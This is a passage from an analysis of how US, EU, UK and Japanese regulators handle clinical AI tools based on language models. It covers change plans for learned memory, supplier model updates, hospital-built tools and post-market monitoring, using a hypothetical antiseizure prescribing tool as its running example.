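The same argument is weaker for learned memory. A company might say that a device designed to learn has not changed when it learns, but the FDA treats automatic retraining as a series of modifications even though the learning procedure was part of the original design. A stored lesson can have a similar effect on patients. In Uganda, Rajesh and colleagues roughly doubled the match rate for first prescriptions of a single drug by adding a memory to a frozen model.

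*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents that learn in use, observes that approval was designed for products that don't change and calls change plans the "regulatory hinge" for these systems. The FDA's review times support that view. It took 85 days to clear the insulin app UpDoc, so a tool that learns every week couldn't wait for a separate clearance for each update. The company would need either to have a change plan or to freeze the tool's memory before authorisation.

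A plan for memory also seems possible in principle. The company can specify the kind of change, the limits and the tests without knowing the lessons in advance, just as it can for retraining without knowing the new weights. Memory has an advantage over retraining, because a clinician can read a lesson before it takes effect.

These rules apply to the manufacturer, but a hospital that rewrites the prompt on its own initiative may take on some of the manufacturer's duties.

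### A change plan for learned memory

A company might propose something like the following for the antiseizure tool. The numbers are illustrative.

*Description of modifications.* The tool may add, revise or delete lessons about which of several suitable drugs to list first for adults at planned clinic visits. Lessons may not change doses, warnings, safeguards or the patients the tool is intended for. Each hospital has its own memory of at most 50 lessons, which the company updates manually no more than once a month.

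*Modification protocol.* Each update goes through five steps:

1. The tool drafts a lesson only after seeing the same pattern in at least ten visits, with three or more doctors, over six months.
2. A neurologist and a pharmacist at the hospital approve or reject it, and reject any pattern that a drug shortage explains.
3. The company runs the updated tool on a fixed set of 400 past cases from several hospitals. Independent neurologists have already marked the acceptable drugs for each case.
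4. The update passes if it produces no new dangerous recommendation and the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of more than three points against both the original and the current version.
5. The company releases the update under a new version number, tells the doctors what changed and keeps the old version ready. It restores that version within a day if the new one contributes to serious harm or if doctors reject its advice much more often than before.

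*Impact assessment.* The expected benefit is advice that fits the hospital's patients and practice. The main risks are that the tool learns a bad habit, that two lessons conflict, and that many small changes add up to a large one. The company reviews the whole memory every six months and compares the tool's performance with and without it.

The lamotrigine shortage is the reason for the first two steps. A two-month shortage would easily meet the two-visit minimum that Rajesh and colleagues set in their simpler version. Human approval is slow, but automatic screening may not be reliable enough. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes a small model that decides which experiences enter a memory. Even after the model was trained for this task, its agreement with the reference labels was 0.735, where 1 is perfect.

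The fourth step depends on how many answers an update changes. Suppose that the new version gets ten cases wrong that the original got right, and gets six right that the original got wrong. Its score falls by 4 cases in 400, or one point. If *b* cases get worse and *c* get better out of *n*, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) / *n*.

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √16 / 400, or about two points. The true loss could be just under three points, so the update narrowly passes. If 30 cases got worse and 26 got better, the score would still fall by one point, but the margin of error would be 3.7 points and the update would fail. An update that changes many recommendations therefore needs a larger test set, even if its average score barely changes.

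Testing on old cases also guards against forgetting. *MedEvoEval* (2026) tested simulated doctors that accumulate experience over a stream of 500 cases. Memory raised their overall score on 200 new cases by about 0.05 and shortened consultations. However, the study also estimated that earlier performance declined slightly after later learning.

One weakness of a fixed test set is that the company can reuse it while revising the tool. If the company drafts ten versions of a lesson and keeps the one that scores best, it has tuned the tool to those 400 cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed set stops being independent once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't prevent this. The company could limit this tuning by having an outside group run the test and report only a pass or a fail, with a second set reserved for the six-monthly review.

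The other weakness is that a lesson that is right only for hospital A may score badly on cases from several hospitals. This is why the neurologists mark every acceptable drug instead of a single best one. Separating local lessons from general ones would also help. *HEM-Med* (2026), a system for recommending medication at several hospitals, counts how many hospitals show each link between a patient's condition and a drug, then stores experience common to many hospitals separately from experience specific to one. The antiseizure tool's maker could use the same method and test widely shared lessons as a global change. But agreement between hospitals doesn't prove that a lesson is sound, because a national drug shortage would affect them all.

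The plan keeps doses out of the memory because a test of this size can't show they are safe. If 400 cases produce no dangerous dose, the company can rule out only rates above about 0.75%. A fixed safeguard that blocks excessive doses is more dependable.

Going back to an earlier version is easier when a tool learns through a memory than with many other kinds of learning. Rajesh and colleagues keep every version of the memory, so their system could return to an earlier one without retraining. But they also keep a growing file of proposed lessons, from which the system writes its rules. If the company restored an old memory to remove a bad rule, it would also have to delete the entries in that file that support the rule, or the tool could learn it again.

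### When the supplier changes the model

A company can avoid unexpected changes to the foundation model by pinning the version, which means keeping the tool on one dated release. If the weights are openly available, the company can run its own copy for as long as it likes. If the supplier hosts the model, pinning works only until the supplier retires that release.

If the company doesn't pin the model, a supplier could change it overnight at hospitals A, B and C. A change that needed a new clearance would then already be affecting patients, and the company could be breaking the law without having done anything, because the regulation has no exception for changes that begin with a supplier.

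The contract therefore needs to require the supplier to announce model changes well in advance. UpDoc's 85 days covered only the FDA's review, and the antiseizure tool's maker would first have to test the new model and prepare an application. With 30 days' notice, the maker could probably do little except withdraw the tool. Six months to a year would be more realistic. The maker could also run a fixed set of cases every night to detect unannounced changes, although small ones would be hard to distinguish from the model's normal variation.

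A better general model isn't necessarily better inside an existing product. In *MedicalRSI*, two models scored 62.8 and 65.0 without added instructions and tools. Adding these improved one model's score substantially but raised the other's by only 0.7 points. Two such models could score nearly the same on the supplier's own benchmarks, which would not show this difference.

A tool's stored lessons may still work after the company replaces the underlying model. *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* tested a frozen library of experience, built with one model, on six others, including models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It reports that the results support moving such a library between models. The company would still have to test the new combination, since a lesson that corrects one model's habit could make another model overcorrect.

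The FDA hasn't decided how to treat these updates. Covington reports that the agency has asked for comments on how manufacturers can detect and respond to them, mentioning contracts and technical controls. A change plan might cover them, although UpDoc's doesn't cover a new language model. A plan could allow a later release from the same supplier if the whole product passed all its original tests again. The FDA might not find this specific enough, because the new model might not exist when the agency reviewed the plan.

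The FDA's proposed voluntary master file could also help. It might include a model card, a standard summary of how the supplier built and tested the model. With the supplier's permission, a device company could refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any use in a device.

One objection is that suppliers have little reason to take part. Device companies are probably a small share of their customers, and a supplier would have to disclose trade secrets and keep the file current without getting an authorisation of its own. Confidentiality makes disclosure less risky, and a supplier that wanted medical customers could use a file to attract them. But if a supplier refuses, a device company can only choose another one. The EU's AI Act instead requires most suppliers to give basic information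 to the companies that build on their models.

A master file would also be more useful at the first application than afterwards. It describes a particular model, so it goes out of date when the supplier releases a new one. To use master files for change control, the FDA would need suppliers to update them before each release and tell device companies they had done so.

### Change rules in the European Union and Japan

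Two laws apply to a company selling the tool in the EU. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the company must tell its notified body about substantial changes it plans to make to its quality system or range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must also approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The antiseizure tool is more likely to be in Class IIb, where the company's contract with the notified body sets out much of the detail about which changes to report.

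The phrase "significant change" has a narrower role in EU device law. Devices with certificates under the older directives can stay on sale for a transitional period only if their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. A new product like the antiseizure tool wouldn't have such a certificate.

The Regulation requires a new product identifier when a software modification changes performance, safety, intended use or the interpretation of data. It gives modified algorithms and database structures as examples, but doesn't mention prompts or learned memory. A new identifier isn't the same as a new assessment, but the examples suggest that EU law, like the American test, isn't limited to changes in a model's weights.

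The AI Act will add its own test for medical devices from August 2028. It will require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the company didn't foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the company determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

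This resembles the American exception, and the plan for the antiseizure tool's memory could serve as the documentation. But the AI Act's exception doesn't remove the duties under device law, so the company would have to agree with its notified body that the monthly updates were acceptable under both laws. An unplanned replacement of the foundation model could also end the tool's grace period, if the company had sold the tool before August 2028 and the replacement counted as a significant change in design.

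Since September 2020, Japan has had a system of advance plans for medical devices, known as IDATEN. A company asks the authorities to confirm its plan for a future change. After carrying out the agreed tests, it notifies the authorities before making the change, instead of applying for a new approval. Under an American plan, the company normally records each change in its own files and doesn't have to notify the FDA first.

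The Japanese method lets the regulator know which version is in use, but it suits occasional improvements better than local learning. If the antiseizure tool had a separate memory at each of 30 hospitals and the company updated each one monthly, the company might have to send 360 notices a year. It could instead combine lessons from all the hospitals into a single tested update twice a year, but the tool would then lose most of its local adaptation.

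## What rules apply when a hospital builds the tool or alters a bought one?

The manufacturer, which has so far been a company, must gather evidence and control changes. A hospital can become the manufacturer if it builds its own tool or makes certain changes to one it has bought. Language models make both easier, because a hospital can now produce treatment advice by giving a general model a prompt and access to its patient records.

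### Tools that American hospitals build for themselves

Suppose hospital A's own doctors and engineers build the antiseizure tool and use it only on A's patients. Under US law, the tool is a device if it falls outside the exclusion for decision support, regardless of who built it or whether a company sells it.

The hospital may still avoid FDA review, because only those who must register as device makers and plan to distribute a device commercially need a 510(k). *Exemptions for device establishments*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), exempts licensed practitioners who make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice". That description fits a neurologist who writes a dosing program for her own patients, but it is a poor fit for a hospital with hundreds of doctors. The list also exempts hospital staff who use a "previously manufactured device" to provide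 a service, which describes using a bought tool rather than building one.

Hospital A could also argue that it isn't distributing the tool commercially. Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Part 807*, a copy of the registration rules, defines commercial distribution as distribution of a device "held or offered for sale", and excludes transfers within one corporate group. But US courts have sometimes treated a product as held for sale when a doctor uses it on paying patients, so this argument could fail. The exemption for custom devices doesn't cover the tool either. According to eCFR's *Exemption from premarket notification*, it applies to devices for a named patient or for a particular physician's sole use, whereas A's tool advises many doctors about every patient with epilepsy.

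In practice, hospitals depend heavily on an FDA enforcement policy. The agency generally does not intend to regulate practitioners who create medical apps solely for use in their own practice, including by colleagues in the same group, according to National Law Review. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) states that it is nonbinding and gives nobody any rights, so the agency could change course without new legislation.

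A similar arrangement applied to tests that laboratories develop for their own use. For decades the FDA maintained that these tests were devices but mostly did not regulate them. In 2024 it issued a rule to start regulating them, and in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that such tests are professional services. A hospital could make the same argument about its own software, but the argument would probably be weaker because Congress has listed the software functions that are not devices, which implies that others can be.

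*Bridging the gap*, a 2026 opinion article in The Lancet Digital Health by Corso, Kim and colleagues, argues that this uncertainty has let existing practice continue. Health systems know that some of the decision support software they use falls under FDA oversight, but the rules are ambiguous and enforcement is light. The article traces the history of the rules but doesn't measure how common unreviewed tools are. Corso and colleagues worry most about high-risk software that shapes standard care. They want public disclosure of decision support software, structured talks between industry and the FDA, and clearer guidance.

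The rules apply unevenly to tools that predict sepsis. The FDA regards a sepsis alert as a device function, and Prenosis went through the De Novo route in 2024 to sell one. Yet in a 2025 letter to the White House science office, AI leaders at UC San Diego Health and UCSF Health wrote that health record vendors can deploy AI tools in hospitals "with minimal oversight", while AI companies must go through the FDA. They added that boards that review patient research borrow the FDA's standards, so university researchers may face more scrutiny than a record vendor with an equivalent model. A tool that comes with the record system may therefore be less regulated than one the hospital built.

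Home-built tools can also do a lot of good. The letter credits a sepsis model developed and used at UC San Diego with reducing sepsis deaths there by 17%, or about 50 a year. That estimate comes from comparing periods before and after the hospital introduced the model, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall.

HIT Consultant (2025) reported that a federal rule required vendors of certified record systems to disclose the purpose, logic and inputs of the AI tools they supplied, but did not cover tools from other companies or from the hospital itself. Under that rule, Hospital A would not have had to give its doctors this information about its own tool.

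### The European exemption for in-house devices

The European Union deals with hospital-built devices explicitly. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, exempts devices that a health institution both makes and uses from most of the Regulation. They must still meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements. No notified body assesses them, as Team-NB's *When would a notified body be involved in relation to in-house devices*, from the notified bodies' association, confirms. Hospital A could therefore use a tool that a company could sell only with a certificate, provided that it met all of these conditions:

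| Condition in Article 5(5) | What hospital A would have to do |
|---|---|
| No transfer to another legal entity | Keep the tool within its own organisation |
| An appropriate quality management system | Follow set procedures for building, testing and changing the tool. Outside certification is optional |
| No equivalent device on the market meets the patients' specific needs at the appropriate level | Explain in writing why no commercial product is good enough |
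| Information for the authorities on request | Justify making, modifying and using the tool |
| A public declaration | Identify the tool and state that it meets the safety requirements, or explain where it doesn't |
| Technical documentation | Record the design, intended purpose and performance, and build the tool accordingly |
| Review of clinical experience | Study how the tool performs in use and correct any problems |

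The exemption doesn't cover manufacture on an industrial scale, and member states can restrict particular types of in-house device.

The condition about equivalent devices will become harder to meet as companies certify more language model tools like Prof. Valmed. Hospital A could justify its own tool by arguing that it reads epilepsy notes and kidney results, but it would need a new argument if a company certified a product that did the same.

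The ban on transfer is the rule that affects reuse most directly. Hospital A can't avoid it by keeping the software on its own servers and giving hospital C's doctors a login. EAHP (2024), the association of hospital pharmacists, published a draft of the official guidance that allows remote use only if the hospital does not make the device available to another legal entity. A could probably offer C's patients remote consultations in which A's own neurologists use the tool. Those patients would benefit, but C's physicians still could not use the tool themselves.

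The Commission's pending bill to revise the device regulations would relax these conditions for laboratory diagnostics. LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, sets the present and proposed texts side by side. A hospital could transfer a test to another health institution if the interest of public health, patient safety or patient health justified it, or in a public health emergency. Both institutions would have to keep the test traceable, and the recipient would report incidents to the hospital that made it. The bill would also delete the condition about equivalent devices.

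Transfer is still prohibited for now. The antiseizure tool is not a laboratory test, so hospital A would benefit only if the final law relaxed the parallel article for other devices in the same way. Even then, saving hospital C the price of a commercial product would be a weak justification for a transfer, and C's lack of a neurologist would be a better one.

Great Britain has no matching exemption for software. MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* explains that the 2002 Regulations exempt diagnostic tests that a hospital makes and uses on or near the same premises, but contain no exemption for general medical devices. A hospital in Belfast, where the EU rules apply, could therefore rely on a written exemption for its own antiseizure tool, but one in Liverpool could not.

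### When a user takes on the maker's duties

A hospital that buys a tool normally remains a user. Under Article 16 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the hospital takes on the manufacturer's duties if it changes the device's intended purpose or modifies the device in a way that may affect its compliance. Adapting a device for an individual patient within its intended purpose does not trigger these duties.

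Article 25 of the AI Act contains a similar rule. The Act calls the company responsible for an AI system its provider. A hospital becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or in use
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

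The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system under the Act. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

Read literally, the two EU laws could subject a hospital's altered version of a certified tool to lighter AI rules than the original. The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if it needs third-party assessment, and a device that qualifies for the in-house exemption does not. A hospital that modified a certified tool and met every condition of Article 5(5) would therefore no longer have a high-risk system, and Article 25 would not make it the provider. Regulators may well resist that reading, since the risk to patients has not fallen.

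The US FDA defines a remanufacturer as anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. A remanufacturer has the same duties as a manufacturer. The FDA has not specified in any text when editing a prompt makes a hospital a remanufacturer.

### Three cases

*A hospital edits the prompt of a bought tool.* Hospital C adds its line restricting recommendations to the drugs in its pharmacy. If the maker offered this setting and tested it, C is using the device as intended. Now suppose doctors at C tire of warnings about missing kidney results, and staff delete the instruction that produces them. In the EU, C would probably become the manufacturer of the altered tool, because the deletion affects the tool's safety.

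C might then try to rely on the in-house exemption. The draft guidance that EAHP published counts a significant modification as manufacture if the original maker did not intend it and it affects the product's conformity. But C would have to explain why the unaltered tool, which is on the market, could not meet its patients' needs, and irritation with warnings is a weak reason.

In the United States, C's doctors could claim the practitioner exemption, which covers altering devices as well as making them, but it would at most excuse them from registration. The company's clearance would not cover a version without the warnings. Vaidya reports that provider groups argue for holding makers responsible, but their argument is weak when the hospital made the dangerous change. A maker can prevent much of this risk by locking the safety instructions and letting hospitals choose only among settings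 it has tested.

A hospital licenses a general chatbot that its supplier does not offer for any medical purpose. Hospital staff connect it to the patient record, write a prompt about antiseizure drugs and tell the neurologists to use it. The hospital has now given the product a medical purpose, so the hospital is the manufacturer. A doctor who asks the same chatbot a question on his own is not a manufacturer, because he has not built anything.

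In the United States, A's tool could still qualify for the decision support exclusion, but A would have to build reliable limits on the questions the tool answers and the data it retrieves. Gottlieb's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (AEI, February 2025) warned that the FDA might automatically classify tools that combine complex clinical information as devices, especially inside a record system. The FDA has since relaxed some of its conditions. HIT Consultant notes that federal privacy law applies to the patient data in either case.

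In the EU, A would need the in-house exemption or a certificate. It would have to show that the tool meets the safety requirements, although it knows only what the supplier discloses about the model. Labelling the output "for information only" may not help much. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the law uses a tool's intended purpose to determine whether it informs or drives a decision, while its actual influence depends on how people behave. If the neurologists accept nearly every suggestion, the label is a poor description of how they use the tool. From August 2028, A would also become the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act if the tool counted as high-risk.

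*A hospital gives its own tool to a partner.* Hospital A built the antiseizure tool, and hospital B asks for a copy. If one American company owns both hospitals, the transfer stays outside commercial distribution, but that exclusion does not apply if they have separate owners. A could then argue that a free copy is not a sale, but it would no longer be using the tool solely in its own practice. If it charged B, it would be in much the same position as any other company that sells a device.

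The EU's rule is stricter because it depends on the legal entity. Hospital A could not give Hospital B the tool, even for free. This would hold even if both belonged to the same group, as long as they were separate companies. B could build its own version from a description A published, but B would then be the manufacturer and need its own quality system and documentation. It is unclear how much finished code A could include before the description counted as a transfer.

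Neither ownership nor legal form is a good guide to whether the tool will work at B. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) studied why one company's sepsis model performed differently across nine hospitals in a single American network. An American group could lawfully copy A's tool, including what it wrongly learned from the lamotrigine shortage, to a children's hospital the group owns. But EU law would stop A from sharing the tool with a separate university clinic that treats very similar patients.

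### Should hospitals have rules of their own?

In an October 2026 opinion piece in JAMA Health Forum, Gottlieb argued that Congress should create a separate legal framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

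Clinical laboratories offer one model for such a framework. *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine* (Herman, Reece and Weissman, 2024) proposed overseeing decision support in a similar way, with both federal and hospital involvement. Under US laboratory law, the government certifies the laboratory, which must check each test before reporting patients' results. Many laboratories must also analyse samples from an outside body to prove their accuracy. A hospital could similarly earn permission to build tools, then validate each one itself and run it on sealed test cases from outside. It would not need a separate federal review every time its neurologists improved a prompt.

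The AI leaders at UC San Diego Health and UCSF Health took the contrary view in their 2025 letter, which predates Gottlieb's article. They asked for a unified approach to health AI tools, whether a record vendor, an AI company or a researcher develops them, arguing that equivalent functions carry similar risks. Their own systems are among the better equipped, yet they wrote that health systems lack the expertise and resources to prevent AI-related harm. The chief executive of CHAI was among the co-signers.

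Their argument is convincing about the standard of safety, since an excessive dose of levetiracetam does the same harm whether a company or a hospital wrote the software. It is less convincing about the evidence needed to meet that standard. If hospital A uses its tool only on its own patients, it doesn't have to prove that the tool works at hospital C. It can test the tool on the records and patients it will serve, and its staff can find out when a drug shortage has caused the tool to learn a misleading pattern. A lighter procedure for such a tool could be reasonable, with the same limits on dangerous errors. That reasoning no longer applies once A shares the tool, so a framework for academic centres would need to require further evidence before a model left the centre that built it.

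## How is the tool monitored once hospitals use it?

The manufacturer is subject to most of the legal duties to monitor a device after sale, although hospitals have most of the information about how well it works. These duties don't cover decision support software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device.

### Duties in the United States

Under the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect in February 2026, a manufacturer must collect feedback, handle complaints, deal with products that fail their specifications and make improvements. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, listed these duties in comments reported by RAPS. If a physician at hospital C writes to the company that the tool keeps missing kidney results, the company must record the complaint, evaluate it and decide whether to tell the FDA. The company has no complaint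 to evaluate if the physician corrects the dose without reporting the problem.

*Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists the events that the company must report to the FDA: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Individual clinicians and patients may report whatever they choose.

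A company that corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk normally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. The FDA usually classes such an action as a recall, even if no device is returned. A software recall is often an update or a letter warning users, so the antiseizure tool could be counted as recalled because its maker repaired the kidney data connection, even while doctors kept using it.

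The FDA can add conditions for particular devices. It can require a study after approving a high-risk device, and the special controls for a De Novo device can include monitoring. Section 522 of the device statute also lets the agency order surveillance of certain Class II and III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The antiseizure tool might qualify. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, notes that the FDA has called this authority limited and acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly.

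### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to look for problems actively instead of waiting for complaints. Each manufacturer needs a surveillance plan that lists the data it will collect and the results that would make it reconsider the device's risks and benefits. Manufacturers must also write a safety report at least once a year for Class IIb devices, which probably include the antiseizure tool, and at least every two years for Class IIa devices. Great Britain has required surveillance plans since June 2025, even for Class I devices that nobody outside the company has reviewed.

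The Regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if the rise could significantly affect the balance of risks and benefits. This trend rule suits software that gives advice better than a rule about single events does, but it works only if someone counts the incidents.

| Event | Manufacturer's duty | Hospital's duty |
|---|---|---|
| US: death | Report to the FDA, usually within 30 days | Report to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days |
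| US: serious injury | Report to the FDA, usually within 30 days | Report to the manufacturer within 10 working days |
| US: malfunction that could seriously harm someone if it recurred | Report to the FDA, usually within 30 days | None |
| EU: death or unexpected serious decline in health | Report to the national authority within 10 days | Depends on national law |
| EU: most other serious incidents | Report to the national authority within 15 days | Depends on national law |
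| EU: significant rise in less serious incidents | Report to the national authority | Depends on national law |

From August 2028, the AI Act will give hospitals monitoring duties of their own. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must monitor it according to the manufacturer's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents to them immediately.

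Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and lets a device company build this into its existing surveillance plan. Some of the data may come from hospitals. The two articles are connected because a manufacturer can specify in its instructions what each hospital should measure and send back. If the instructions only said to "monitor performance", hospital C would have little guidance on what to measure, and the manufacturer would receive little data it could analyse.

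### What the manufacturer can see

If the company runs the antiseizure tool on its own servers, it may be able to see the notes the tool received and the advice it gave, as far as privacy law and the contract allow. The company may see none of this until somebody complains if a hospital runs the tool on its own computers.

Even a company with full logs usually doesn't know what happened to the patient. For example, its logs might show that the tool recommended 1,000 mg of levetiracetam a day, while the hospital's record shows that the physician prescribed that dose, the patient became drowsy and unsteady, and a later blood test found poor kidney function. The company and the hospital may both be unaware that the supplier changed the underlying model the week before.

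In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their tools, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in an opaque model and some rural hospitals lack the staff for ongoing measurement. Both points are reasonable, but vendors can't measure patients' outcomes without data from the hospitals. The association also asks the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to excluded decision support, which would leave hospitals to check those tools themselves.

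### The record of reports and recalls

Researchers have counted reports and recalls of AI devices in the United States. Most of these devices analyse images or signals, so the counts provide almost no direct evidence about language models.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Of these, 5.2% had adverse event reports, and manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Since more devices had recalls than reports, some recalls apparently began with something other than an adverse event report, such as a company's own testing.

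*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2025, linked 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. The study counts a recall once for each device it covers, so there were fewer than 182 separate faults. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 recalls (60%), and another 44 involved delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended. Monitoring therefore seems particularly valuable in the first year, although the early recalls may also reflect companies looking harder at new products.

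In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found fewer recalls, in 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. They tested whether weak evidence before sale predicts a recall. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

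Individual reports can be hard to interpret. In about three years on the market, the TruDi Navigation System, a sinus surgery device, drew unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The increase justifies an investigation but doesn't prove the AI was at fault. More surgeons may have been using the device, and the count doesn't show how many operations went well.

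### Why bad advice seldom becomes a malfunction report

Surgeons can often tell when a navigation device has pointed to the wrong place. Bad advice about drugs is easier to miss, and several things have to happen before a report of it reaches the FDA's database.

Someone has to recognise the harm and connect it with the tool. People with epilepsy have seizures even on well-chosen drugs, so a seizure after a poor recommendation looks like part of the disease. Drowsiness from too much levetiracetam looks like an ordinary side effect. Because the physician approved the prescription, the error also looks like the physician's own. If the physician catches the mistake before anyone is hurt, the hospital has no duty to report it.

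The error must then count as a malfunction. US regulations define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. StarFish Medical, an engineering consultancy, points out that if a diagnostic device is supposed to be right 90% of the time, a single wrong answer may not be a malfunction. Suppose the antiseizure tool's specification is that experts should accept 95% of its recommendations. The tool could meet that specification and still make a bad recommendation. If the acceptable share fell to 85%, the tool would fail its specification, but a physician who sees three epilepsy patients a month would have no way of knowing.

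The reporting form is another obstacle because, according to the American Hospital Association, it offers only the categories of malfunction, injury and death. The association suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients who use the device. Researchers also have to search by manufacturer and device name, then sort the reports into standard problem codes. Ren and colleagues used 27 top-level categories, one of which covers all software problems, from a frozen screen to an AI system's errors. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well such a system captures problems specific to AI.

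Better forms would help researchers, but they wouldn't show how many times doctors had used a tool. Ten reports from 1,000 uses is a much higher rate of reported problems than ten from a million. To estimate how often a tool gives bad advice, someone has to examine a known number of its outputs, including those that nobody complained about.

### What the FDA has asked about monitoring

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that retrospective tests and static benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It proposed no new policy but asked which measures, data sources and tools people already use, what should trigger a closer look, and how to balance expert review with automation. FDA was most interested in methods already in use at scale.

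The FDA received more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers' groups wanted the agency to rely on existing quality rules. Hospitals and surgeons supported monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. Patients asked for openness about model updates, and for measures that include extra appointments, delays and distress. Injury reports don't record the burden on people whom a tool repeatedly sends for unnecessary blood tests.

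The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale. That argument is weak for the antiseizure tool, because its advice can change while its model stays locked. The group's stronger argument is that existing rules already require companies to act on feedback. But RAPS reports that problems with complaint handling and feedback are among the most common that inspectors have recorded under the new quality regulation.

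The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers, MedTech Dive reports. The agency suggests monitoring for drift, having independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and periodically repeating the tests from before authorisation (re-benchmarking). It also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the work, and Hall Render notes that the FDA acknowledges someone would have to evaluate those agents too. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. The FDA also raises the possibility of accepting less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring.

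### Changes in inputs and outputs

The easiest form of monitoring is tracking input and output drift, which a computer can do continuously and without medical judgement. Input drift is a change in the data the tool receives, such as more elderly patients, shorter notes or fewer kidney results. Output drift is a change in what the tool produces, such as higher doses, more refusals or a different mix of drugs.

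Suppose hospital A uses the antiseizure tool at 200 visits a week, and the tool normally ranks lamotrigine first at 30% of them. With only chance variation, the weekly share would fall between about 24% and 36% in 95% of weeks. If it dropped to 15%, staff would have good reason to look for a cause, such as a new lesson in the tool's memory. At hospital C, counting the patients without a kidney result would reveal the problem with scanned images in the first week, if someone knew how many results to expect.

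A change in these figures does not prove harm. Lamotrigine recommendations might fall because the clinic has begun seeing more patients who have already tried the drug. Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. With 95% limits, one stable measure triggers a false alarm about once every 20 weeks, and ten independent stable measures trigger one about every two weeks. The hospital can widen the limits, but it will then take longer to notice a real change.

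Performance can also worsen while the figures stay the same. If a new guideline advised against a drug for some patients and the tool kept recommending it, the advice would be worse even though neither the inputs nor the outputs had changed. Someone with clinical knowledge has to read the advice to detect this.

### How many outputs must clinicians review?

Suppose that 2% of the antiseizure tool's recommendations contain a serious error and a change raises the rate to 4%. Clinicians review a random sample, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With *p*<sub>0</sub> for the old rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> for the new one, the number of reviews needed is approximately

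*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)))<sup>2</sup> / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

Detecting a rise in the serious error rate from 2% to 4% would take about 390 reviews. The hospital would expect about eight serious errors in those reviews at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

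At 20 reviews a week, one hospital needs about 20 weeks to reach 390 reviews. If it uses the tool at 200 visits a week, the tool will make 4,000 recommendations in that time, with about 80 more serious errors than before. Ten hospitals that pool their reviews reach 390 in two weeks.

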